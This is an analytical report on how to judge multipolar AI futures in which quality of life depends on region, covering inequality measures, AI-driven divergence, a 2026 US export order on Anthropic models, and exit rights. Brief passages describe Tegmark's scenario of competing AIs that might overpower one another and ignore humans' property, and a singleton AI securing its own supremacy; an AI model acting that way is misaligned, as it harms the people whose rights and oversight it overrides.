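# Judging futures in which quality of life depends on where one lives

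## Why a world of unlike places is hard to judge

A multipolar future is one in which no single state, company or artificial intelligence (AI) system controls the world. Several powers remain independent after very advanced AI arrives, and each governs its own territory with its own AI systems. One territory might be rich and free while its neighbour is poor or cruel, and people would mostly live where they were born. To judge whether that future is better or worse than another, we have to weigh lives that differ mainly because of where people live, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how to do that.

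The word "multipolar" comes from the study of international relations. Leo and Pablo (2021) explain in a wiki entry on polarity that the field calls a world with one centre of power unipolar, a world with two bipolar, and a world with more than two multipolar. They also record a looser use, for any world with more than one centre, and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for it. The looser use is better for judging places, since a world split between two rivals raises much the same difficulty as one split among twenty.

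*Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of the first part of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, defines such a scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. It may arise unplanned, or people may choose it because they think it safer. Bostrom considers what would follow if cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrived quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Owners of capital would collect all the income, an enormous amount, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. If every new person or copied program drew on a common pool of resources, the population would grow until the pool ran short, but this need not happen if parents had to provide for their offspring from their own resources. Governments can decide regulation,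 property law, redistribution and the rules of the common pool, so two neighbouring states with identical machines could give their citizens very different lives.

### Many powers, or one power with many zones

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the opposite case a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans.

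A singleton need not make every place alike. Bostrom allows for one that contains a great variety of independent agents, and for one that works so quietly in the background that its inhabitants hardly notice it. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a range of different societies and regions. We therefore can't tell whether a world is a singleton or multipolar just from the differences between its places. A territory of gardens and concerts could lie beside one of forced labour in either kind of world, and daily life could be the same in both. If some agency above both territories could end the forced labour tomorrow but lets it go on, they are zones under one ruler. If the free territory would have to bargain with its neighbour, pay it or fight it to end the forced labour, the world is multipolar.

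Regional differences under a singleton and those in a world of several powers differ in who could change them and how secure they are. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that anyone who owns property under a singleton owns it at the singleton's whim. The same would be true of a region's laws. In a world of several powers, Bostrom points out, a state that ruins itself comes under outside pressure. Rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may spread into it, and flourishing neighbours may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face no such pressure. But Bostrom also says a good singleton could prevent arms races and the extreme inequality that arises when one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. Bostrom lists surveillance and mind control among the technologies that could make a singleton permanent.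 Presumably a regional tyrant could use them too, which would weaken the outside pressures just when people most needed them.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that defends decentralised futures, treats the two kinds of world as ends of a spectrum, with a few governments running separate national AI projects in between. Bostrom's singleton category also includes worlds without a ruler, such as one where everyone follows the same self-enforcing moral code and the code is detailed enough to coordinate them. For judging places, the useful test is the narrower one of whether any single agency could overrule the people who run a region.

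Nobody knows which kind of world is coming. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not, partly because human organisation had grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* leans weakly against the fastest route to one, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that no rival can keep up. This would require the AI to double its capability in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. If the leader is months ahead and each successor takes three to six months to train (the essay's figure for January 2026), it gets few rounds of improvement before others catch up. The essay is highly speculative by its own account, and faster ways for an AI to learn would change the calculation.

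Power over AI is currently divided. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group working to strengthen AI supply chains, and China has inspired a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan signed up to both within about three weeks, but Chan and Tang (2026), in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, cite experts who think countries' freedom to choose may be narrowing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is a little more hopeful, arguing that although no middle power can match the United States or China alone, together such countries could keep some real choice. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a contest in which private laboratories also increasingly rival nations in power and reach.

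Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that a division among powers would affect ordinary lives, because institutions shape how a society absorbs a technology. The European Union has strict AI laws and long-standing social protections, which may help it cope with job losses. China's Communist Party tightly controls both deployment and public debate, and some Chinese models already refuse politically sensitive requests. The United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička thinks branching paths are more likely than one uniform course. The argument is based on mechanisms and on precedents such as the standardising of railway gauges, so it gives good reason to expect divergence but little idea of its size. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the Global South, adds that most of the world's people live in regions with comparatively low output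 and weaker institutions, and that existing power will shape who gains from advanced AI. If that is right, the most populous places could be among those that gain least.

### Two invented worlds

To compare such futures, this report defines a region, or place, as a territory whose inhabitants live under the same rules and the same AI systems. A region need not match a country. Ten states that adopted one bloc's laws and AI models would form a single region, while a state that ran one AI system in its capital and another in a border province would contain two. A regime is the rules, rulers and AI systems that govern life in a region. Worlds also differ in location dependence, which is how much a person's quality of life depends on the region they live in.

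Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. It differs from wealth and from usefulness, since a life that does others a great deal of good may go badly for the person themselves. A life at zero on the welfare scale is neither good nor bad for that person, and a life below zero is, taken as a whole, bad for them. A score below zero is not a judgement on the person's worth. Adding up welfare requires the strong assumption that ten points are the same amount of benefit whoever receives them and wherever on the scale that person starts. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could measure welfare so finely.

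An aggregation rule is a method for turning the welfare of many people into a judgement about the whole world. Examples include adding up everyone's welfare and considering only the welfare of the worst-off person.

In the four-region world, ten billion people live in regions A to D and, for simplicity, everyone within a region is equally well off. The alternative is the uniform world, where the same ten billion people all live at welfare 35. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show the effect of switching from the four-region world to the uniform one.

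| Region | People (billions) | Welfare of each person | People × welfare | Change for each person | Change for the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | 180 | −55 | −110 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 120 | −25 | −50 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 100 | +15 | +75 |
| D | 1 | −40 | −40 | +75 | +75 |
| All four | 10 | | 360 | | −10 |

The four-region world has a total of 360 billion points and the uniform world has 350 billion, so someone who judges by the sum must prefer the four-region world. Yet everyone in C and D, six billion of the ten, would be better off in the uniform world. Their gains would total 150 billion points, but the four billion people in A and B would lose 160 billion. Judged by the sum, the four-region world is exactly as good as one in which all ten billion people live at 36. Many people will find that hard to accept, because a billion people in the four-region world live at −40 and nobody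 in the other world does.

The margin is small enough that the totals would tie if life in D were at −50 or life in C at 18. Better measurement could therefore change which total is higher, but it would not remove the disagreement, because someone who cares most about the billion people in D has no reason to change their judgment when the total moves from 360 to 349.

Moving the zero point does not change the difference between the two totals, because both worlds have the same number of people. If every life in both worlds is scored 50 points higher, the totals become 860 and 850, still 10 apart. But the inhabitants of D would then have lives at 10, a little good for them, and the objection that the four-region world contains lives worse than neutral would no longer apply.

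Nor can a head count settle things by itself. It ignores the size of gains and losses, so that a tiny benefit to six billion would outweigh the ruin of four billion. It can also contradict itself once there are more than two options. Suppose three groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| World Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three groups are better off in X than in Y, two are better off in Y than in Z, and two are better off in Z than in X. Anyone who always sides with the larger number therefore has circular preferences and cannot say which world is best. Six billion people would gain from the uniform world, which is a serious reason to favour it, but concluding that it is better also requires an argument about how much each gain and loss should count.

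### Good for whom, good where, good overall

Asking how good the four-region future is can mean asking how good it is for a given person, how good each place is, or how good the whole is. Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions and assuming that the others are settled too.

The table is enough to judge how well a given person's life goes. A woman in D has a life at −40, and improvements in A don't raise that figure if her own life stays the same. The average is 36, but nobody has a life at that level.

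A would-be migrant, or a government looking for institutions to copy, needs to know how good each place is to live in. Population doesn't affect this judgment, so D would be just as bad a place to live if it had only a thousand people. Because everyone within a region is equally well off here, the four welfare figures give the answer directly. Real regions have both rich and poor people, so judging them would require a rule for aggregating welfare. People also disagree about whether welfare figures capture everything that makes a place good. Some would call a contented but unfree region worse than its welfare suggests, because they think a regime can wrong people without making them miserable. Others think freedom matters only insofar as it makes lives go better, in which case the welfare figure already includes it.

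Population matters again when we judge the whole. In a simple sum, a D of a thousand people would barely change the total, while a D of a billion would lower it by 40. The whole also has features that no single region has, such as the 130-point gap between a life in A and a life in D. We can't tell from the table whether that gap is bad in itself, beyond what it is like to live in D.

Bostrom's case against a singleton shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. If a singleton goes bad, he writes, "a whole civilization goes bad", whereas a single failed state leaves the others standing. This argument compares whole worlds, and it counts in favour of one with many powers. It is much weaker from the point of view of the woman in D, whose region has already gone bad. The survival of A helps her only if A gives her somewhere to go or puts pressure on her rulers.

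## How much of a life depends on where it is lived

In the four-region world, anyone who knows which region a person lives in also knows how well that person's life goes. Real countries are less uniform, and a rich person in a poor country may live better than a poor person in a rich one, so location dependence is a matter of degree. Economists mainly measure it either by calculating how much of the world's inequality lies between places and how much within them, or by estimating what the same person would earn in two different places.

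### Splitting inequality into two parts

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is the easiest measure of inequality to split. For any set of regions,

total variance = variance between regions + variance within regions

The variance in people's welfare is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance that would remain if everyone had the average welfare of their region. The second is the average of the variances within regions, weighted by population. Location dependence is the first part divided by the total.

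The average in the four-region world is 36, so A is 54 points above it, B 24 above, C 16 below and D 76 below. Squaring those distances and weighting them by population gives a variance between regions of 1,404. Quality of life doesn't vary within the regions, so location dependence is 100 per cent. If half the people in every region instead lived 20 points above the regional average and half 20 points below, the variance within regions would be 400, the total 1,804, and location dependence 78 per cent. If the halves lived 40 points above and below, location dependence would drop to 47 per cent.

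D averages −40 in all three versions, and the gap between D and A stays the same. Location dependence can fall because regions have become more alike, or only because differences within them have grown. It also depends on where borders are drawn. If the better-off half of each region lived in a city with its own laws and AI systems, counting those cities as separate regions would return location dependence to 100 per cent, even though no one's quality of life had changed.

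For incomes, economists often prefer a Theil index, which compares incomes by their ratios. One version divides the world's average income by each person's income, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over everyone. Take two countries with equal populations:

| | Income of poorer half | Income of richer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Country 2 | 40 | 120 | 80 |

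The world's average income is 50. The index for the whole world is 0.367, the average of the logarithms of 50/10, 50/30, 50/40 and 50/120. If everyone had their country's average income instead, the index would be 0.223. The remaining 0.144 is inequality within the two countries, so about 61 per cent of the total is inequality between them. A Theil index doesn't work for welfare in the four-region world, because −40 has no logarithm.

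### How well a country predicts an income

Milanovic, in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), used household surveys from in or near 2008, covering 118 countries and 94 per cent of the world's population. Milanovic split each country's people into 100 equal groups from poorest to richest, adjusted their incomes for local prices, and tested how well country alone predicts the logarithm of income. Country accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in log income when every country counted equally, and 66 per cent when populous countries counted for more. Each figure is a between-country share of variance, as defined above, with log income in place of welfare.

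A country's output per person and its Gini index (a measure of income inequality that runs from 0, where all incomes are equal, to 100, where one person has all the income) together account for 61 to 66 per cent of the variation. Among people at the same position in their national income distributions, such as the poorest twentieth in every country, these two measures account for about 90 per cent.

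A person's place in the national income distribution also affects which kind of country is better for them. For someone in the poorest twentieth, each extra Gini point is associated with an income almost 6 per cent lower, and the country would need to be about 7.5 per cent richer to make up for it. National inequality makes little difference to people somewhat above the middle, and the richest gain from it. A poor person could therefore have a higher income in the more equal of two countries even if its average income were lower.

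Milanovic concludes that effort and luck can't play a large role in the global distribution of income, and calls the estimate a lower bound on unequal opportunity because including sex, race and parentage would raise it. But the country where people live can predict their incomes without causing them. Suppose the other three regions sent everyone with a painful, incurable illness to D. Location dependence could still be 100 per cent, yet moving a patient from D to A wouldn't help them. Real migration can't have sorted people on anything like that scale, since about 97 per cent live in their country of birth. Still, a childhood in a poor country may leave a person with less schooling or worse health, and they would still have those disadvantages after moving to a rich one.

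### The same worker in two countries

The place premium is the extra pay a worker gets from working in one country instead of another, holding the worker's abilities fixed. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2019), in *The Place Premium*, estimated it for the United States against 42 developing countries. Because no one can work in both places at once, they compared different people. The working-paper version, *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (2016), used records from around 2000 of about two million wage earners, some still living in the 42 countries and others who had already moved to the United States.

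The economists first compared men aged 35 to 39 who had nine to twelve years of schooling, entirely in their home country. After adjustment for prices, those in the United States earned 6.8 times as much on average as those who had stayed, and 4.5 times as much for the median country.

Migrants may also be unusually able or determined. If so, they would have earned more than their neighbours at home too, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of place. Clemens and colleagues used theory and other evidence about who migrates to calculate how low the true ratio could be. Their lower bound averages 5.65, with a median of 3.95, and ranges from 1.7 for Morocco to 16.4 for Yemen. On average the gain is at least $13,700 per worker per year in purchasing power.

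This is much better evidence that place itself matters than a regression on countries can give. But the estimate describes people who moved when relatively few could, and wages in both the countries they left and the countries they moved to might change if hundreds of millions followed. Wages also measure only part of a life, since a man who earns five times as much in Houston may see his children once a year. On the other hand, price-adjusted wages may understate the gain for someone who sends much of the money home, where it buys more. At official exchange rates, the like-for-like wage ratio averages 18.9.

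### Two centuries of gaps between countries

Income did not always depend so much on where people lived. *Global Income Inequality, 1820-2020* (Chancel and Piketty, 2021) estimates the world's income distribution over two hundred years from surveys, tax data, inheritance records and national accounts. It splits the Theil index as above. It also calculates how many times more the world's richest tenth would earn per person than its poorest half if everyone received their own country's average income.

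| Year | Share of inequality between countries | Richest tenth's income as a multiple of the poorest half's, using country averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | about 10% | under 4 |
| 1980 | over 55% | over 20 |
| 2020 | about 30% | just over 9 |

Two things lowered the share after 1980. Countries became more alike, as income per person rose from 20 per cent of the world average in 1980 to 109 per cent in 2020 in China, and from 16 to 41 per cent in India. Inequality within countries also grew, which would have reduced the share even if no poor country had caught up. Gaps between countries in 2020 were still about as large as in 1900. The World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, reported in 2022 that inequality within countries now exceeds inequality between them, but the relevant chapter is based on Chancel and Piketty's paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

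Milanovic's Theil calculations give much higher shares for inequality between countries, falling from 81 per cent in 1988 to 70 per cent in 2008. Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Milanovic used household surveys, whereas Chancel and Piketty added tax records and national accounts, which tend to capture more of the income at the top and so increase measured inequality within countries. Their long series also merges some countries into larger areas, which can only lower the between-country share. In both studies, the share has fallen since the 1980s, but its level is far less certain.

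In VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship*, Milanovic predicts that the fall will continue and that class may again matter more than location, as it did in the mid-nineteenth century. But the gap between rich and poor countries is so large that a century of much faster growth in the poor ones would not remove what he calls "citizenship rent", the extra income a person receives for belonging to a rich country.

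### Whether AI widens the gaps

The United Nations Development Programme warns that, without deliberate intervention, AI could cause another rise like the one before 1980. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the steam engine. Around 1800 most countries were poor and there was almost no income gap between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead in both income and life expectancy.

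Part of its case is about who can use AI. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, while China holds nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents. The other part is about who AI would hurt. Women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 5 per cent. The figures on jobs compare groups of workers rather than countries, so they are evidence of growing inequality within countries at least as much as between them.

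Chancel and Piketty attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence to colonial and military domination, which let European states control raw materials, shipping and trade. China and India's combined share of the world's manufacturing fell from 53 per cent in 1800 to 5 per cent in 1900. If Chancel and Piketty are right, the most important thing about AI may be who can use it to coerce others, which a count of internet connections would not measure.

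The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is more hopeful. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. The bank recommends that poorer countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs, and only later, if at all, build frontier models. It has high hopes for "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work by text message or on basic phones and can bring scarce expertise to farmers, nurses and teachers.

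Traffic is weak evidence of catching up. Middle-income countries contain most of the world's people, so half the traffic is less than their share of the population, and the figure doesn't measure use in the poorest countries. The bank itself expects slow gains where electricity, schools, institutions or local data are lacking. UNDP names many of the same obstacles but also thinks AI could help poor countries leap ahead. The two institutions differ mostly in emphasis.

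The World Bank and UNDP could both turn out to be right. Suppose AI raises every income in Country 1 by half, taking the average from 20 to 30, and doubles every income in Country 2, taking the average from 80 to 160. People in the poorer country are much better off, as the World Bank hopes, but the share of total inequality that lies between the two countries rises from 61 to 69 per cent, as UNDP fears. AI could also reduce that share without helping poor countries, if the incomes of machine owners rose far enough above everyone else's within each country.

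### What a divided world might cost each side

Rivalry between powers could make it harder for lagging economies to catch up. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model two economies, one advanced in AI and one lagging. Firms produce with labour, ordinary capital and AI capital, such as data centres, chips and model weights. Greater hostility between the two economies raises the cost of holding assets across the border, which slows the flow of investment and makes imported AI capital more expensive. The lagging economy uses less AI capital to begin with, and its firms can borrow only up to 50 per cent of the value of their capital, compared with 75 per cent in the advanced economy.

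The economists measure the damage as the percentage of lifetime consumption lost compared with a world without this fragmentation. The size of the loss depends on how hostile the two sides are and on whether AI mostly complements workers or replaces them.

| Hostility (0 to 1) | AI complements workers: advanced | AI complements workers: lagging | AI replaces workers: advanced | AI replaces workers: lagging |
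|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.08% | −0.92% | −0.21% | −1.35% |
| 0.6 | −0.31% | −1.99% | −0.83% | −3.79% |
| 0.9 | −0.74% | −3.32% | −1.86% | −6.48% |

The lagging economy loses more than the advanced one in every case, and in the mildest case the advanced economy gains slightly. A third country on good terms with both blocs, modelled on Mexico, gains 0.5 to 0.7 per cent by acting as a go-between when hostility is moderate, but almost nothing when it is extreme. This gives states such as Kazakhstan some reason to join both blocs while they can.

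The sizes of these losses deserve little trust because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its formula and estimates imply that the cost of holding foreign assets rises by only about 3 per cent as hostility goes from 0.3 to 0.9, but the text describes it as almost quadrupling. The breakdown by wealth also doesn't match the overall loss. With hostility at 0.3 and AI replacing workers, every wealth quintile in the advanced economy loses at least 0.5 per cent, but the reported loss for the whole economy is 0.21 per cent.

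The direction of the result is more believable, but it follows from the assumptions. When Toledo and Montes-Rojas gave both economies the same AI share and borrowing limit, the two economies lost equally. So the model shows how a lagging country could suffer more, provided that it does find it harder to borrow and depends more on foreign AI. The model leaves out war and the possibility that a government forbids foreigners to use its country's AI models.

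### Nineteen days in June

The United States did this in 2026. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the letter put Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls that covered foreign persons and every location outside the United States.

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and including its own foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company called the order disproportionate.

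At the end of the month the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that users would start to regain access on 1 July. Officials had still not told the company why they imposed the restrictions, according to Zafar (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. Anthropic has since replaced both models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it introduced in November. The UK AI Security Institute, a foreign government body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. Foreign access has therefore resumed at least in part, though the department could presumably restrict it again.

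An interruption of nineteen days can't have changed many lives, but it shows how quickly one government could make access to the best AI depend on nationality and location. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic cut everyone off. They would have kept it if the company had sorted its customers by nationality, as the order allowed. A country that followed the World Bank's advice to adopt existing tools would be exposed to such orders, which is a good reason to also follow the Bank's advice to make sure that national systems work with several providers.

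The order is also hard to account for if regions are defined as territories. It gave French and American engineers who live and work together in San Francisco different rights to the same AI system. If governments grant access to AI by citizenship, a measure of location dependence that sorts people only by address will miss some of how nationality affects their lives.

### What income leaves out

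Our World in Data's *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2019) identifies birthplace as the strongest determinant of life expectancy and education as well as income. Freedom, safety and surveillance are harder to measure, but there is reason to think some of them depend on place even more than income does. A rich family in a poor country can buy a generator, private medical care and a security guard, but it can't so easily buy a free press. If a regime uses AI to read every message, it reads those of the wealthy too, and a chatbot that refuses political questions will refuse them whether the user is rich or poor.

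Suppose two regions have equal populations, and in each of them half the people have an income worth 30 points of welfare and half have one worth 50. Location dependence is zero if welfare is judged by income alone. Now suppose freedom adds 20 points to every life in the first region, and the lack of it takes 20 points from every life in the second. The variance within regions is still 100, but the variance between them is now 400, so location dependence is 80 per cent, though it would still appear to be zero in a survey of incomes.

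The error can also go the other way. Police may protect one district and terrorise the next, or a regime may watch one minority closely and leave everyone else alone. These differences are within a region, so including them could lower measured location dependence. The place premium also leaves out such harms. A worker who triples her wages by moving may end up with an employer who can have her deported for complaining.

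Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how many points of welfare freedom is worth. If it adds or takes away 5 points in the example instead of 20, location dependence is 20 per cent instead of 80. People who agree about every income, law and camera in the two regions could therefore still disagree about whether location determines most of a person's quality of life there or only a small part of it.

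## Regimes people can leave and regimes they cannot

A bad region does much less harm if people can leave it. If A would welcome the billion people in D tomorrow, their prospects would be far better than their present lives, although the table of the four-region world would look the same until they moved. Several writers who have imagined an Earth under many regimes rely on the freedom to leave to restrain the worst ones. They disagree about who would protect that freedom, and in some of the worlds they describe nobody does.

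### Pictures of a divided Earth

A divided Earth could come about without anyone planning it. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, and early differences between them could last. A developer's choice of training data and the rules it adds after training affect how a model behaves. These effects, which Jedlička calls "foundational imprints", may pass to the model's successors. Two blocs could therefore go on using AI systems with different values long after the people who chose those values had retired. In this scenario, nobody guarantees a right to leave, and each state decides who may leave and who may enter.

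In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined two more orderly ways of dividing the planet. In one, which he calls a libertarian utopia, property rights determine the borders. Competing AIs, far more intelligent than any human, own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers. Humans, robots and hybrids share the mixed zones. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on never to sell land there to non-humans, and machines as intelligent as humans are banned there. Life in these zones resembles life today, with more money and fewer diseases. But the only rule common to all the zones is the protection of property, so some people may live in squalor or indentured servitude and nobody has to help them. Tegmark doubts that this world would last. One AI might overpower the others, and the AIs might see no reason to respect the property of humans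 they don't need.

In the other scenario, a single benevolent AI rules the Earth and divides it into sectors for learning, art, parties, wildlife, old-fashioned farming, various religions and much else. People can travel between sectors quickly. A few rules apply everywhere, such as a ban on harming others, and each sector adds its own. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, the AI lets them choose between jail and permanent banishment. If they leave, they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. Daily life varies enormously between sectors, but this world is a singleton because one AI could change the rules of any of them.

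The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), proposed a similar variety without a ruler who designs it. People differ so much that no single community could be best for everybody, so Nozick described a framework within which they could found, join and leave communities. According to a SuperSummary study guide, he distinguished "associations", which people may leave whenever they like, from "east-berlins", which some inhabitants are not allowed to leave. According to Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, the central authority's main job would be to protect the framework, for instance by stopping communities from invading one another.

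Scott Alexander worked out many more of the details in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on the blog Slate Star Codex. In the essay, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any like-minded group big enough to settle one. Conservative Christians found a community, as do libertarians, social justice activists and dieters who don't want open boxes of donuts at work. A united government, UniGov, bans war between the communities and limits pollution that crosses borders. Above all, it protects the right to leave. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov burns the city of any community that tries to stop them.

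In *Societal and technological progress as sewing...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities. They doubt that people would ever converge on one ethics, however long and well they reasoned together. They would have each community shape the AI systems it uses, within limits set by society as a whole, while users, developers, platforms and regulators share authority over those systems. No community should grow strong enough to threaten the rest. A community can be a trade union or a religious group as well as a territory, and a person may belong to several. The paper proposes no right to leave. It relies on courts, legislatures and negotiation to settle conflicts, so an unhappy member's main remedy would presumably be to press for change within the community.

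### Why free movement narrows gaps

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout asked how a government could find out which public services people want, given that they may hide what they want so as to avoid paying for it. He answered that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. In his model they know what every community offers, have many to choose from, and can move at no cost. Their income comes from dividends, so they don't need to live near a job.

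Suppose a devout person would have a quality of life of 70 under a strict religious regime and 30 under a secular one, and an unbeliever would have the reverse. If both can move freely, both end up at 70. The two places still differ as much as before, but neither person would gain by swapping, and the remaining differences between the places reflect taste.

When people have the same tastes, free movement narrows gaps between regions because newcomers change the places they move to. Suppose everyone in the four-region world can move, and a newcomer is as well off in a region as the people already there. Suppose, for illustration, that every hundred million arrivals lower welfare in A or B by one point, perhaps by making housing more expensive. At first, people from C and D choose A. Once three billion have arrived, A has fallen to 60, the same as B, so the other three billion divide equally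 between the two. Nobody can then gain by moving again.

| Region | People before (billions) | Welfare before | People after (billions) | Welfare after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | 6.5 | 45 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 3.5 | 45 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 0 | – |
| D | 1 | −40 | 0 | – |

D never improves in this example, and its former inhabitants are better off only because they left. The world's total rises from 360 billion points to 450 billion, but the original inhabitants of A lose half their welfare, which gives them a strong motive to close the border. They would lose less if newcomers caused less crowding, and they might even gain if newcomers brought useful skills.

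Movement could also improve D itself. Alexander suggests that if workers were free to take jobs nearby, their oppressors would have to treat them better, for example by letting them unionise. This pressure depends on the rulers needing the workers. A regime whose machines did all the work might be glad to see people go, or might not care, and would have much less reason to reform.

A large gap that persists therefore needs explaining. A well-informed person whom A would accept would stay in D only if the burden of moving outweighed the 130 points they would gain. Few burdens are that large, so a closed border, a guard or ignorance is a likelier explanation. The averages alone can't prove this, since people who would fare badly anywhere may have gathered in D. But workers who move from poor countries to rich ones get large pay rises, which suggests that today's barriers are high.

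Small gaps in quality of life between places are weaker evidence of a barrier to moving than large ones. Alexander notes that Americans can move between fifty states by getting in a car and renting a room, and that Canada is nearby, rich and mostly English-speaking. Yet few of them move for policies they prefer, because they have property, friends, family and jobs where they live.

AI could make where people live depend less on their jobs. In Tegmark's mixed zones, most humans who owned land have sold a little of it to AIs in return for a permanent income, much like the dividends that people live on in Tiebout's model. But if a region pays its residents an income only while they live there, and no other region has work for them, they are more tightly bound to it than any employee, who could at least hope to find a job elsewhere.

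### The argument from exit

It is tempting to conclude that a regime is acceptable as long as its members may leave. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Every member is free to leave, can afford to, and has somewhere else to go.
2. Every member knows what the alternatives are like and can judge them.
3. Anyone who stays under these conditions prefers the regime to the alternatives.
4. If every member prefers a regime to the alternatives, it is acceptable.

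Under this argument, outsiders would not have to decide how other people should live. Alexander compares it to religious freedom, which lets Catholics and Protestants live in peace without settling which is right. A strict religious community and a permissive one could likewise exist side by side, provided nobody had to live in one that was wrong for them.

People may stay in a place without preferring it. Bader argues that staying is a sign of approval only where neither coercion nor the cost of moving explains it. People may also stay because they wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, because they lack the willpower to leave, or because they fail to coordinate. For example, a thousand friends might all prefer another region, yet each stay because the others have not left. Bader adds that a state more active than Nozick's might be better at removing such obstacles, for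 instance by making moves cheaper.

Even a sincere preference for staying shows only how a region compares with the alternatives. If every other region were at −50, the people of D might all choose to remain at −40, free and well informed, and D would still be a terrible place. The argument therefore works only if at least one alternative is decent. It also covers only a regime's effects on its own members, since a regime that pleases all of them may be poisoning its neighbour's river.

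Departures can harm those who stay, too. If D's doctors leave first, its sick are worse off, although every doctor had a right to go. Bader describes a community that would fail without one member, who would rather live elsewhere. Forcing that person to stay would let everyone else have the community they like best, so someone whose only aim is for as many people as possible to live where they prefer has no reason to object. Alexander worries about parents who use a high-tax community's excellent schools and then move away to avoid the taxes. In his world, UniGov charges them extra tax in their new home. The money might have to go to UniGov rather than to the community they left, because it would be outrageous to make a lesbian pay a community that had oppressed her. Such a tax may be fair to the people left behind, but it makes leaving more expensive.

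The argument therefore fails as it stands, because free and informed people can stay in a bad place when everywhere else is worse. But if people could easily move somewhere decent and choose to stay, outsiders should hesitate before calling their lives intolerable.

### People who cannot use the exit

Nobody chooses the regime they are born under. Alexander imagines conservative Christians who settle an island to escape a godless world and then have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can leave for free as an adult, but as a child she may not know that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore sets strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities and explains how to apply to leave. In Tegmark's sectors, the AI gives all children a similar basic education.

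These lessons would help, but they can hardly outweigh a whole childhood, and somebody has to decide what counts as a neutral account of the world. Parents who moved to get away from outsiders' values will not welcome an outsider teaching their children. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful futures after AI matches human abilities, points out more generally that people already disagree about where protecting individuals ends and overriding a community begins, and gives religious education as one example. Alexander concedes that there is no perfect solution, and he is surely right that some such education is better than none.

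Adults raised to be content are harder to help. Bader observes that if we judge a community only by whether its members want to leave, rulers can make it count as a utopia by brainwashing them, or even by killing everyone who is dissatisfied. AI might make brainwashing easier. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and treated them as a source of safety when separated from their mothers. A regime that gave every family a talking robot carer could teach children loyalty from infancy, and anyone who left might have to leave the carer behind.

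Education about alternatives helps such people less, because someone can know all about life in A and still have learned to despise it. A long visit, with a guaranteed return, would be a better test. But if the visitor came to prefer A, D's rulers could say that A had merely shaped her too, and they would have a point, since every upbringing shapes what people want. It seems more telling if a regime stops its people from hearing criticism. UniGov is surprisingly lenient here because it lets each community decide how much outside information to admit, so a child might learn about other ways of life only in the compulsory class.

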